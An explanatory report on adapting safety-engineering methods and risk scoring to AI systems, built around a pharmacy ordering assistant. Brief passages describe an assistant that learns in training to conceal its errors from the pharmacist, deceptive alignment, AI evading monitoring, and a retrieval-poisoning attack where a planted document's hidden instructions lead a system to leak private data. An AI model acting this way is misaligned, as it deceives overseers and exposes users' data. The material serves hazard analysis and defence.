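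The standard treats software differently from hardware because past failures are a poor guide to how often a program will go wrong. The team considers how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, instead of estimating a probability. The more control the software has, the more thoroughly the team must analyse and test it, so an assistant that drafts orders for a pharmacist would need less scrutiny than one that places them. The pharmacy's assistant appears to be somewhere in between, since a pharmacist checks each box. But that check doesn't catch the outdated dose, so the team should treat the assistant as if it acted alone in that case.

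In a 2022 paper, Khlaaf and four co-authors had already adapted the standard to language models that write code. Khlaaf later admitted that the paper left it unclear how to apply the method across many uses. A team that adopts MIL-STD-882E still needs a way to find hazards, and it could use STPA, FMEA or both. The standard organises the work and FMEA does one part of it, so the team doesn't have to choose between them.

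### What practitioners think

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

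The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work, which many of them did through free-form brainstorming. FMEA seemed familiar, but several noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how users and the system affect each other. They also wanted guidance on whether to count the company's losses or the public's.

Participants liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed, but they expected it to require more training and wanted evidence that it works before investing in it. One ethicist warned that a control diagram replaces social life with simplified stand-ins. Participants also doubted that a team could use either method to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use.

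The participants worried most about their own companies, which reward product teams for launching things. One product manager thought engineers would take part only if companies dramatically changed those incentives. An earlier eight-participant study by Martelaro and colleagues found similar obstacles and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning.

The interviews recorded first impressions from people who had no expertise in safety engineering and hadn't tried FMEA or STPA on a real product. They are good evidence about what would make companies reluctant to adopt either method, but they can't show which one finds more hazards.

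### Trying STPA on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of AI. The first was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second was a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was image generators used to draft storyboards for videos.

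They found that the main concepts and steps of STPA worked for all three, with some adaptation. The models differ in how far people can see inside them, how independently they act and how complex their outputs are, so each type made different demands on the analysis. The researchers used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE. They think the method helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, and trace each harm to somebody who can reduce it.

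The researchers chose cases where they could work closely with the developers, and they judged the results themselves. They didn't have a second team analyse the same systems with FMEA. The work also took considerable effort. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, and the analysis of the image generators required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

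STPA may be worth such effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects and judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result, though an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

The effort required has led several researchers to look for help from AI. Carlucci's team had a language model suggest how unsafe actions could arise, then checked its suggestions. The team warns that using a model this way can influence which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed before errors are resolved. A pharmacy that used such a tool would need to assess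 the tool as well as the assistant.

The results of STPA also depend on who carries it out. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make people's judgments easier to inspect but don't remove them. They also declined to rank their hazards because they had no operational data on frequency or consequences. A company with hundreds of unsafe actions on its list would have to set priorities another way.

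The same team tried a third approach, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variation even when controls work as designed. For example, a pharmacist might check boxes slightly faster as orders increase, while the software team relaxes an alert that gives too many false alarms. Each change could be reasonable alone, but together they would weaken two safeguards. STPA could miss this if the team analysed the written procedures and didn't watch people at work.

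### What transfers poorly

Older methods of hazard analysis worked well partly because the systems were predictable. Barrett and colleagues point out that most of those systems behaved the same way each time, didn't learn, and had explicit, fixed objectives. AI systems often lack these properties, which causes three practical problems.

Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, engineers set a target failure rate for a safety function by assigning it one of four integrity levels. A function at the second level that operates only on demand should fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The chain could plausibly set such a target for the ordinary software that blocks controlled drugs. Setting one for the language model would be much harder, because its error rate depends on what customers ask and how they phrase it, and both change over time.

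Software failure rates were hard to measure even before machine learning, so engineers develop software more rigorously as the danger increases. They write careful specifications, analyze the code, and sometimes prove mathematically that the program does what it should. Khlaaf explains that this rigor gives less confidence in machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

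The second problem is the specification. An engineer can state exactly what a pressure valve must do and then test it, but a requirement like "Give customers helpful advice about their medicines" is too vague to test that way. The chain can write precise rules for the narrower parts of the service, such as never ordering a dose that differs from the doctor's current one.

Third, a safety engineer expects to know which version of a product the evidence describes, which is difficult with a rented model that the supplier can change. Even a part that stays much the same can become dangerous in a new setting. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in important ways that the company didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The pharmacy chain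 should be cautious if a supplier says its model works well for hospitals.

### The closest sector standards

None of the main safety standards is specifically for a pharmacy chatbot, but three are worth borrowing from.

ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, best fits the pharmacy's needs, whether or not the law counts the assistant as a medical device. The manufacturer must trace the sequence of events by which each hazard could lead to harm, then control the risk, with safer design first and warnings last. It must also judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable, which a team that approves hazards one at a time could easily forget.

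A companion document, ISO/TR 24971, has a long list of questions about a device, including how people might deliberately misuse it and whether it holds data critical to a patient's care. The question about data should lead the chain's team to the medication records. Separate guidance for machine learning, AAMI TIR34971, adds hazards such as biased data, users who trust a system too much, and systems that keep changing as they learn.

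ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the older standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its most useful addition for other industries is a lifecycle for datasets, with safety requirements, checks and maintenance. Under this approach, the chain would decide in advance which medicines, ages and kinds of question its test set must cover, and update the set when medical advice changes.

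UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but doesn't set a passing score for the product's performance or prescribe how to build it. Its main attraction is a very long list of things to consider and common mistakes. Some items are mandatory, and a company can omit others if it explains why. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, was the principal author of the first version.

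With lists like these, a team doesn't have to think of every hazard itself and can learn from other people's accidents. The lists are less useful for hazards specific to a new product. For example, no car standard includes a check of the pharmacy chain's copying schedule against the surgery's.

### Safety cases

A safety case is the argument that a developer gives to whoever decides whether to go ahead. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts. For the outdated dose, the pharmacy's might look like this:

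- **Scope:** Repeat orders from customers whose surgeries use the shared record, with the current version of the ordering software.
- **Objective:** The pharmacy never supplies a dose more than five minutes after the doctor has changed it.
- **Argument:** Surgeries send every change within five minutes. The ordering system checks the shared record when the customer orders, and again when the parcel leaves. It refuses the order if the doses differ.
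- **Evidence:** Timed tests at 40 surgeries, a test of the software with 500 changed doses, and records of refused orders from the trial branches.

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer tries to find its weaknesses, and the decision-maker receives both the case and the review. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument proves otherwise. Here, a good reviewer would ask about doses that hospital doctors have changed and what happens when the shared record is unavailable. Each question has an obvious place in the argument, which is harder to achieve with a folder of test reports. For larger systems, engineers often draw the claims and evidence as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

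Safety cases entered the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to oil, railways, aviation and defence. Their supporters thought companies that only followed design rules had too little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. Critics say a safety case can create false confidence because its authors set out to prove that their product is safe. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

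Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI now uses them too. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI safety cases have lost much of what made the original method useful. In other industries, a team starts the safety case early in a system's development and maintains it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, and tend to argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because test planes don't crash. OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release partly address the criticism, but they still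 come after many design decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This is a serious omission because a reader needs to know why those tests are sufficient.

A safety case can also cover only the hazards that somebody has identified. Mylius notes that the leading companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method such as STPA. A company could therefore write a well-argued safety case with a large gap in the hazards it covers.

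Numerical objectives can also be misleading. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No company could test a model for long enough to confirm that its risk is below that threshold. It would have to argue that the model can't do certain things, and add a margin for improvements that users might make after release. The support for the number would come mainly from that argument, so reviewers should spend most of their time on it.

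### Does meeting the designer's intent count as safety?

Khlaaf argues that a system can do what its designers intended and still cause harm. Khlaaf therefore considers alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, a requirement like any other and not a branch of safety. A company that confuses alignment with safety may skip the search for hazards because its model appears to have good values.

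Many researchers of advanced AI see alignment as central to safety. They worry about a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it tried. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case for such a model could rest on alignment, by arguing that the model won't use its abilities in that way. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, account for alignment by treating "deceptive alignment" as a hazardous event and analysing it like any other. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

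The pharmacy example supports both sides. A perfectly aligned assistant would still have ordered Monday's dose on Tuesday, because it didn't know about the change. But an assistant responsible for reporting its own errors to the pharmacist might have learned in training to conceal them, because reported errors lowered its score. The control diagram would still show the pharmacist receiving error reports, but those reports would be false, and any safeguard based on them would fail.

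Alignment is therefore no substitute for hazard analysis, but it matters for safety wherever a safeguard depends on the model's honesty. An assessor can mark these safeguards on the control diagram. If there are many, the team should replace some of them with checks outside the model or produce much better evidence about how the model behaves.

### Does advanced AI need new methods?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so novel that safety has to be reinvented. Complicated machines have long surprised their makers. On one Space Shuttle mission, a cracked diode began to act as a capacitor, and the control modules each read the sensors differently. The researchers also point to large internet companies, which use site reliability engineering to keep enormous, constantly changing systems running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and engineers can delay new features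 once a service exceeds that limit.

This is good evidence that organisations can manage complex software if their leaders are willing to slow down, but weaker evidence about safety. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure. A pharmacy can't accept a certain number of fatal overdoses each year in the way an internet company can accept an hour's outage.

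Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and that this will require significant research into new techniques. Researchers who have tried the older methods on AI also report limits. Carlucci's team needed to change very little to use STPA, but found that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and doesn't allow for an AI system that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their STPA framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's, and that there can't yet be any evidence that it does.

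The two camps are partly discussing different tasks. Kroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with how organisations find hazards, share bad news and decide who is responsible, and engineers have learned a lot about that from decades of accidents. But Kroll and colleagues also ask whether STAMP will carry over to systems that learn from examples, and warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passed an analysis. Buhl and colleagues are more concerned with evidence about the model itself. STPA can show that a safeguard depends on a model reporting its actions honestly, but it doesn't test whether the model does.

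The pharmacy chain can mostly avoid this problem because ordinary software limits what its assistant can order. A developer whose model helps write and monitor the company's own software has fewer limits that are independent of the model. That developer needs the older methods to identify where it relies on the model, and new methods to determine whether that reliance is justified.

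## How are likelihood and severity scored, and can the scores be trusted?

An STPA or FMEA of the pharmacy assistant could easily produce two hundred hazards, and the chain can't deal with them all before launch. Most teams score each hazard for likelihood and severity and start with the highest scores. The scoring takes an afternoon, but the resulting order can be badly wrong.

### The risk matrix and the Hazard Risk Index

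A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Somebody must assign each cell a priority, such as high or low, before placing any hazards in the table. Khlaaf uses a version from MIL-STD-882E called the Hazard Risk Index, which gives each cell a code made of a severity number and a frequency letter. The table below adds priorities from an older edition of the standard, as reproduced in Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021).

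| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | 1A High | 2A High | 3A High | 4A Medium |
| **B Probable** | 1B High | 2B High | 3B Medium | 4B Low |
| **C Occasional** | 1C High | 2C High | 3C Medium | 4C Low |
| **D Remote** | 1D High | 2D Medium | 3D Low | 4D Low |
| **E Improbable** | 1E Medium | 2E Low | 3E Low | 4E Low |

Khlaaf adapts the severity categories to AI. The first includes death and permanent total disability. The second includes discrimination or incitement that may cause mental or physical harm, and errors with serious consequences for many people. The third covers injuries or serious errors that affect a few people, and the fourth covers those that do no long-term harm.

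An outdated dose of a blood thinner could kill a customer, so its severity is 1. If the pharmacy's team considers this unlikely but possible, the hazard is 1D, a high priority. Once the ordering system checks the shared record at every order, the team might change the rating to 1E. The severity stays the same because a wrong dose could still kill. Khlaaf wants teams to recalculate the index after each set of safeguards until no undesirable risk remains.

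A code like 1D shows that a hazard is severe (1) but rare (D), which a single combined score would hide. The likelihood letter is much harder to justify than the severity number. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem and leaves it out of the paper's scope. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

### Multiplying the scores

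In its toolkit, the UK government replaces the codes with numbers from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. These are its bands for likelihood and for financial loss:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

Suppose the pharmacy chain scores three hazards. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the amount.

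| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' conversations | 4% | £2 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £80,000 |
| Refunds for late orders | 60% | £30,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | £18,000 |
| Simultaneous loss of both data centres | 0.0001% | £2 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £2 |

The chain would deal with the refunds first, although the theft has more than four times the expected loss. At these probabilities, the ranking is wrong for every pair of losses that fits the two bands. With the smallest catastrophe in the table, just over £1 million, a 4% chance gives an expected loss of more than £40,000. With the largest minor loss, £50,000, a 60% chance gives only £30,000. Expected loss may understate the problem, since the chain can pay £30,000 in refunds every year but might not survive a loss of £2 million.

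The theft gets the same score as the loss of both data centres, although it is 40,000 times as likely. Any likelihood below 5% scores 1, and most disasters that a safety team worries about are in that band. The top impact band is also wide, because losses of £1.1 million and £1 billion both score 5.

The boundaries also make it easy to adjust scores quietly. If the team raises its estimate for the theft from 4% to 6%, the score doubles to 10. Krisper describes a costlier example from the car industry, where engineers rate how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One rating covers situations that arise "a few times a year", and the next covers those that arise once a month or more. Nobody has defined which rating applies to six times a year, but in a borderline case the choice can halve the cost of development.

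### Per use or per year?

The UK government doesn't say what period or number of uses its likelihood percentages cover, and this can matter more than where the boundaries between scores fall. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses, a rate too low for 10,000 clean test questions to rule out. The chance per use is 0.001%, which scores 1 for likelihood.

A million uses would produce ten failures on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%, which gives a likelihood score of 5. If such an answer could be catastrophic, the hazard's overall score is 5 when the team counts single uses and 25 when it counts a million. If 200,000 users a week each asked one question, the chain would reach a million uses in five weeks.

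The near certainty of at least one failure depends on the failures being independent. If they come in batches of ten, perhaps because one corrupted file affects ten customers, the expected number is still ten, but the chance of any failure falls to about 63%. A team should therefore report the expected number of failures alongside the probability, and use the same time period for every hazard on the list.

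The opposite mistake is to score many hazards separately and forget to consider their combined likelihood. Suppose the team lists 100 independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of happening this year. Each scores 1 for likelihood, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 98%.

### The case against risk matrices

Krisper's main objection is to multiplying likelihood by severity. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only the order of the levels, like places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be much larger than the gap between second and third. Multiplying "likely" by "minor" therefore doesn't give a meaningful result, even if they are scored as 4 and 2.

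If the UK government had numbered the toolkit's impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels would be in the same order and describe the same losses. But the theft would then score 1 × 16 = 16 and the refunds 4 × 2 = 8, which would reverse their priorities.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order even when no scores are multiplied. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Both might count as frequent, but an ounce is negligible and ten pounds is at least marginal, so the weekly spill gets the higher priority. The smaller, more frequent spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

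In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe hazards are also less frequent, a matrix can do worse than chance. In Cox's example, severity and frequency each range from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low, although the product of the two is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is high on one, so the matrix rates it medium, although the product is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every "medium" hazard is smaller than every "low" one.

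*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections transmitted by blood transfusion. The more serious infections were much rarer, but the matrix still put the infections in roughly the right order, with every "medium" risk larger than every "low" one. Cox's reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections to fill a gap in the data. However, the matrix's lack of detail was a problem, because the largest "low" risk was about 1,000 times the smallest.

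Vatanpour and colleagues' standard of comparison is also open to question, because they had to judge severity themselves, with values from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst. On that scale, the common and mostly harmless TT virus is 30 times as great a risk as HIV, which few patients would agree with. Calculating with real frequencies therefore doesn't remove the need for judgment about severity.

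Adding more factors to a risk score doesn't help if it's unclear how each factor is scored. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI company's formula, frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), which gives a score between 1 and 64. The reviewers gave the company 0% for defining its method because it didn't make clear how it scores each factor.

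*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI systems in operation, bases likelihood on how often each kind of problem appears in a public database of AI incidents. The most frequently reported quarter score 5. But a problem may appear often because the product has many users or because journalists find it interesting. Other problems may go unreported because the people harmed don't know the cause, such as a pharmacy customer who falls ill after a wrong dose. The scheme also starts with an impact score of 4, then changes it to 3 for incidents that another database marks as high severity, which looks like a mistake.

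### What a rough ranking is good for

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. I consider this a modest defence of the matrices, and it is a reasonable one for a team that has one afternoon to score two hundred hazards.

A rough ranking quickly separates cases where the priority is clear without a calculation, such as fixing a tenfold overdose before a spelling mistake.

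If people score risks separately and then compare, scoring can also reveal useful disagreements, although Cox counts it as a flaw that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Suppose a pharmacist gives the outdated dose a 4 for likelihood and an engineer gives it a 2. They may discover that the engineer was thinking of software failures, while the pharmacist knew how often doctors change doses. If the team records only an agreed 3, it loses that information.

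The way a team displays the scores affects what people do with them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, which found that a matrix isn't always better than plain text. According to a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, people who see coloured cells prefer to move a risk from one colour to another, even though the colour boundaries are arbitrary. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform.

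A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for a first sort, and to estimate actual numbers for any hazard that could kill somebody, whatever its score. Krisper would abandon matrices altogether and have the team give a plausible range for each quantity, such as 5 to 40 wrong doses a year. Software then draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges and plots the chance that the year's losses will exceed any given amount. This shows the uncertainty that a single score leaves out, but it can't reveal a hazard nobody thought of, and the team still needs a basis for the ranges.

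### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries estimate the chance of rare disasters by breaking them into chains of events. In a nuclear plant, for example, they estimate the probability of each sequence that could damage the reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose AI.

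The assessors begin with the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (the access and tools that let it act), and the parts of life it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it as strong as it could plausibly become while the others stay the same, and ask what harm would then be possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well, such as planning a fraud, as well as harm from its mistakes. They also look at pairs of aspects, because knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

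Next, they trace the causal pathway from the system to the harm, working either forwards from an aspect or backwards from an injury. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a misleading document in the collection that an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document, follows instructions hidden in it, and sends private data to the attacker.

The assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. Some of the estimates come from tests, red teaming or records of the system in operation. Others come from theoretical arguments, for instance that the system lacks an ability the harm would require. Without such evidence, the assessors rely on expert judgment. If a red team got past a filter in 30% of its attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would treat this as partial evidence about the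 probability of one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real conditions.

In an invented example from the pharmacy, 60 pregnant customers a year use the assistant to reorder their usual blood-pressure tablets. A survey suggests that half mention the pregnancy in the chat. In testing, the assistant failed to pass on 9 of 400 such mentions, or 2.25%. Doctors guess that taking the tablets would harm between 1% and 10% of the pregnancies.

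The 30 customers who mention their pregnancy account for about 0.7 unflagged orders a year, and the 30 who say nothing account for 30. Multiplying the total by the doctors' range gives between 0.3 and 3 harmed pregnancies a year. That range is wide, but the calculation is still useful for choosing a fix. The failure the team measured, missing a customer's hints, causes only about 2% of the unflagged orders, so the chain would gain far more by asking every customer who might be pregnant than by making the assistant better at noticing hints.

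Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands that mostly differ by a factor of ten, rather than exact probabilities. This puts a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance several levels apart, whereas the UK toolkit gives them the same score. Team members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, so the result is still a risk matrix, but with much more reasoning behind each entry.

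The likelihood and severity scales need some revision. A chance of one in a billion falls into a gap between the two lowest likelihood bands. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so a pharmacy would have to add lower levels for most of its hazards.

The larger problem is that the estimates are hard to check. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on subjective judgment, may not be perfectly reproducible, and are especially hard to validate for events that have never happened. Experts from high-risk industries liked the structure, but the first user tests used an early version of the workbook, and better ways to check predictions against later evidence are left to future research. For now, the written reasons are probably more useful than the final numbers, because readers can challenge the reasoning.

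### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a limit to compare its score with. Some aviation requirements limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour. AI has few limits this precise, and different bodies set limits in different ways.

The UK government leaves the decision largely to each public body, whose board should ideally sign off a "risk appetite", with five levels from "averse" to "eager" for each category of risk. The sample wording for physical and mental well-being needs care because, read literally, it makes the strictest level, "averse", looser than the next one, "minimal". An "averse" organisation rejects projects with a "high chance" of repercussions, while a "minimal" one accepts only a "low chance".

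Canada's government keeps more control. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that federal projects must complete if they automate decisions about people, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on safeguards. The result places the system on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest requires outside review, a way for a person to override the system, and yearly recertification. A department can still answer too generously, but it can't choose which requirements follow from its score. EU legislators have gone further and banned a few uses, such as social scoring.

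At the pharmacy chain, the board benefits if the assistant saves money, while customers suffer if it gives a wrong dose, so it would be unwise to let the board set the risk limit alone. Regulators could set a minimum standard, and the chain could consult patients about anything stricter. Some industries also expect companies to keep reducing a risk, even one already below the limit, until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

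People should agree on the limit before they see the scores, though they may not keep to it. In *The risk matrix approach*, a study of health care guidelines, professionals first stated what a new intervention would have to achieve, but then included interventions that didn't meet that standard when they wrote the guidelines. They may have had good reasons, but a team that makes an exception should at least record the reason and who approved it.

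### Harms that don't fit one scale

Anyone who ranks a death, a delay and a breach of privacy on one list has to decide how much of one equals how much of another. Wisakanto and colleagues do this openly, so readers can see the values they chose and object to them. At most levels of their severity scale, one death corresponds to about $10 million in damage. At the fourth level, 40,000 deaths appear beside $40 billion, or $1 million per death, which may be a misprint.

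The UK government's impact table is less explicit about how different kinds of harm compare. A "noticeable negative impact" on equity and fairness has the same score as a delay of four to eight hours in accessing a service. More than 24 hours of downtime counts as catastrophic, but the table has no entry for injury or death. For impacts that a team can't measure, the advice is to consult experts and assign a sensible score.

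Violations of rights are especially hard to score because it matters who is harmed, not just how much. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 100 repeat orders a year. If the refusals are scattered among all the chain's customers, they are a nuisance that an apology and a quick delivery can fix. If all 100 customers have foreign names, the chain is discriminating against them. The hazard would get the same score in both cases if the likelihood, the number of refusals and the cost of each were the same.

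The chain also cannot make up for this by delivering everyone else's tablets faster, although a single total would allow that trade. It is better to give such harms their own limits. The chain could compare refusal rates between groups of customers every month. If one group's rate is clearly higher and nobody can find a medical reason, the chain could suspend automatic refusals, even if the hazard's overall score is low.

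## What must be checked after release, and what does the law require?

The pharmacy chain can compare refusal rates between groups of customers only once real customers are using the assistant. Until then, many other figures in its risk assessment are partly guesses. The team can replace those guesses with counts after launch, but it also has to notice if an assessment that was once correct no longer is.

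### From warning sign to decision

For each serious hazard, the team chooses a number staff can track that would change if the hazard got worse. For wrong doses, this could be how many of the assistant's orders pharmacists stop each week. Suppose they normally stop 12. If the errors are independent, the count will reach 20 or more by chance in about 2% of weeks, so an alarm set at 20 would go off needlessly about once a year. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would have about an 82% chance of going off in the first week. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

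Staff record every incident and every near miss, meaning an event that could have hurt somebody but didn't, such as an order that a pharmacist stops. Near misses are usually far more common than injuries, so the team can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. But if one branch's reports fall from ten a month to none, the staff may just have become too busy to write them.

An investigator then looks for the cause. If a pharmacist missed a wrong box, the investigator should also ask why the box was wrong and what else depends on the pharmacist's check.

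The team also corrects the hazard log. Suppose the team estimated that a hazard would occur once every five years, and it has occurred twice in three months. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be about one in 800, so the estimate was probably wrong. Other estimates that use the same reasoning may be wrong too.

Finally, someone with the authority to stop the system decides whether to keep it running. The mildest step is to restrict it, for example by switching off reorders of one medicine. This is quick only if the engineers have already built a way to do it. Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, helps if the new version caused the problem, but an older model may lack recent safety warnings. If the team can't work out how far a problem extends, it should withdraw the assistant. Customers who rely on it for repeat prescriptions would then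 need another way to order before their tablets ran out.

### What should reopen the assessment?

Some events should lead to a reassessment even if no alarm has gone off. These events are best listed before launch, because afterwards someone will usually have a reason to call a change too small to matter.

| Event | At the pharmacy | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the rented model | The full test set, including indirect mentions of pregnancy |
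| New tool or permission | The assistant can change a delivery address | The actor table, since a thief would no longer have to face an identity check at the counter |
| New user group | The chain offers the app to care homes, where one nurse orders for 40 residents | The user table, and the assumption that each account belongs to one patient |
| New country | The chain opens branches in Ireland | Names of medicines, emergency numbers and the law |
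| Incident | A customer takes a double dose after a substitution | The cause, and every hazard that relies on the same safeguard |
| External change | The regulator makes a common painkiller available only on prescription | Answers about that painkiller, and any standing instructions that mention it |

Each event reopens only part of the assessment. The new delivery option would look like a small convenience to the software team, but it removes the chain's best protection against theft of weight-loss injections.

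The list has two gaps. A supplier may change a model without announcing it, so the chain could automatically test the assistant with the same 50 questions every night and alert staff if the answers change. Small changes may also add up to a large one, even if none of them is on the list. A full review every year, whether or not a listed change has occurred, would catch most of these gradual changes.

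### Approving changes in advance

Updates are a harder problem for a regulator that approves products, because a manufacturer that needs a new approval for every update may leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. But if updates never need approval, the original approval soon describes a version that is no longer in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer. As Irigoyen and colleagues note, it treats some AI-based medical software as a medical device. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with such a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission each time. The FDA's guidance, which it first finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. For the pharmacy assistant, they might look like this:

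- **Description of modifications:** The chain may move to the supplier's next minor version of the same model, up to four times a year. The assistant gets no new functions.
- **Modification protocol:** The new version answers the full test set. The note about a pregnancy must reach the pharmacist in at least 391 of 400 test conversations, as it did before launch, and no order may have the wrong dose. Two branches then try the version for two weeks, and engineers must be able to reverse the change within an hour.
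- **Impact assessment:** The team sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, and how several changes might affect one another.

The planned changes must be specific enough to test, so "improve the model" is too vague. The device must also keep its intended use. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer doesn't release it. A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself, may need a new submission.

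A badly written plan can let quality slip. Suppose the pharmacy's protocol allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last. After eight updates, the share of pregnancies that reach the pharmacist could fall from nearly 98% to under 90%, even though every update passed. The team should therefore compare each version with the first approved one, using enough test cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. If two equally good versions were each tested on a separate set of 400 conversations, their numbers of successes would differ by six or more about one time in five.

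The approach also assumes that the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that rents its model would need a contract that requires the supplier to keep the version unchanged and to give notice before retiring it.

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

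### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which is the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. According to the National Law Review, one group is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

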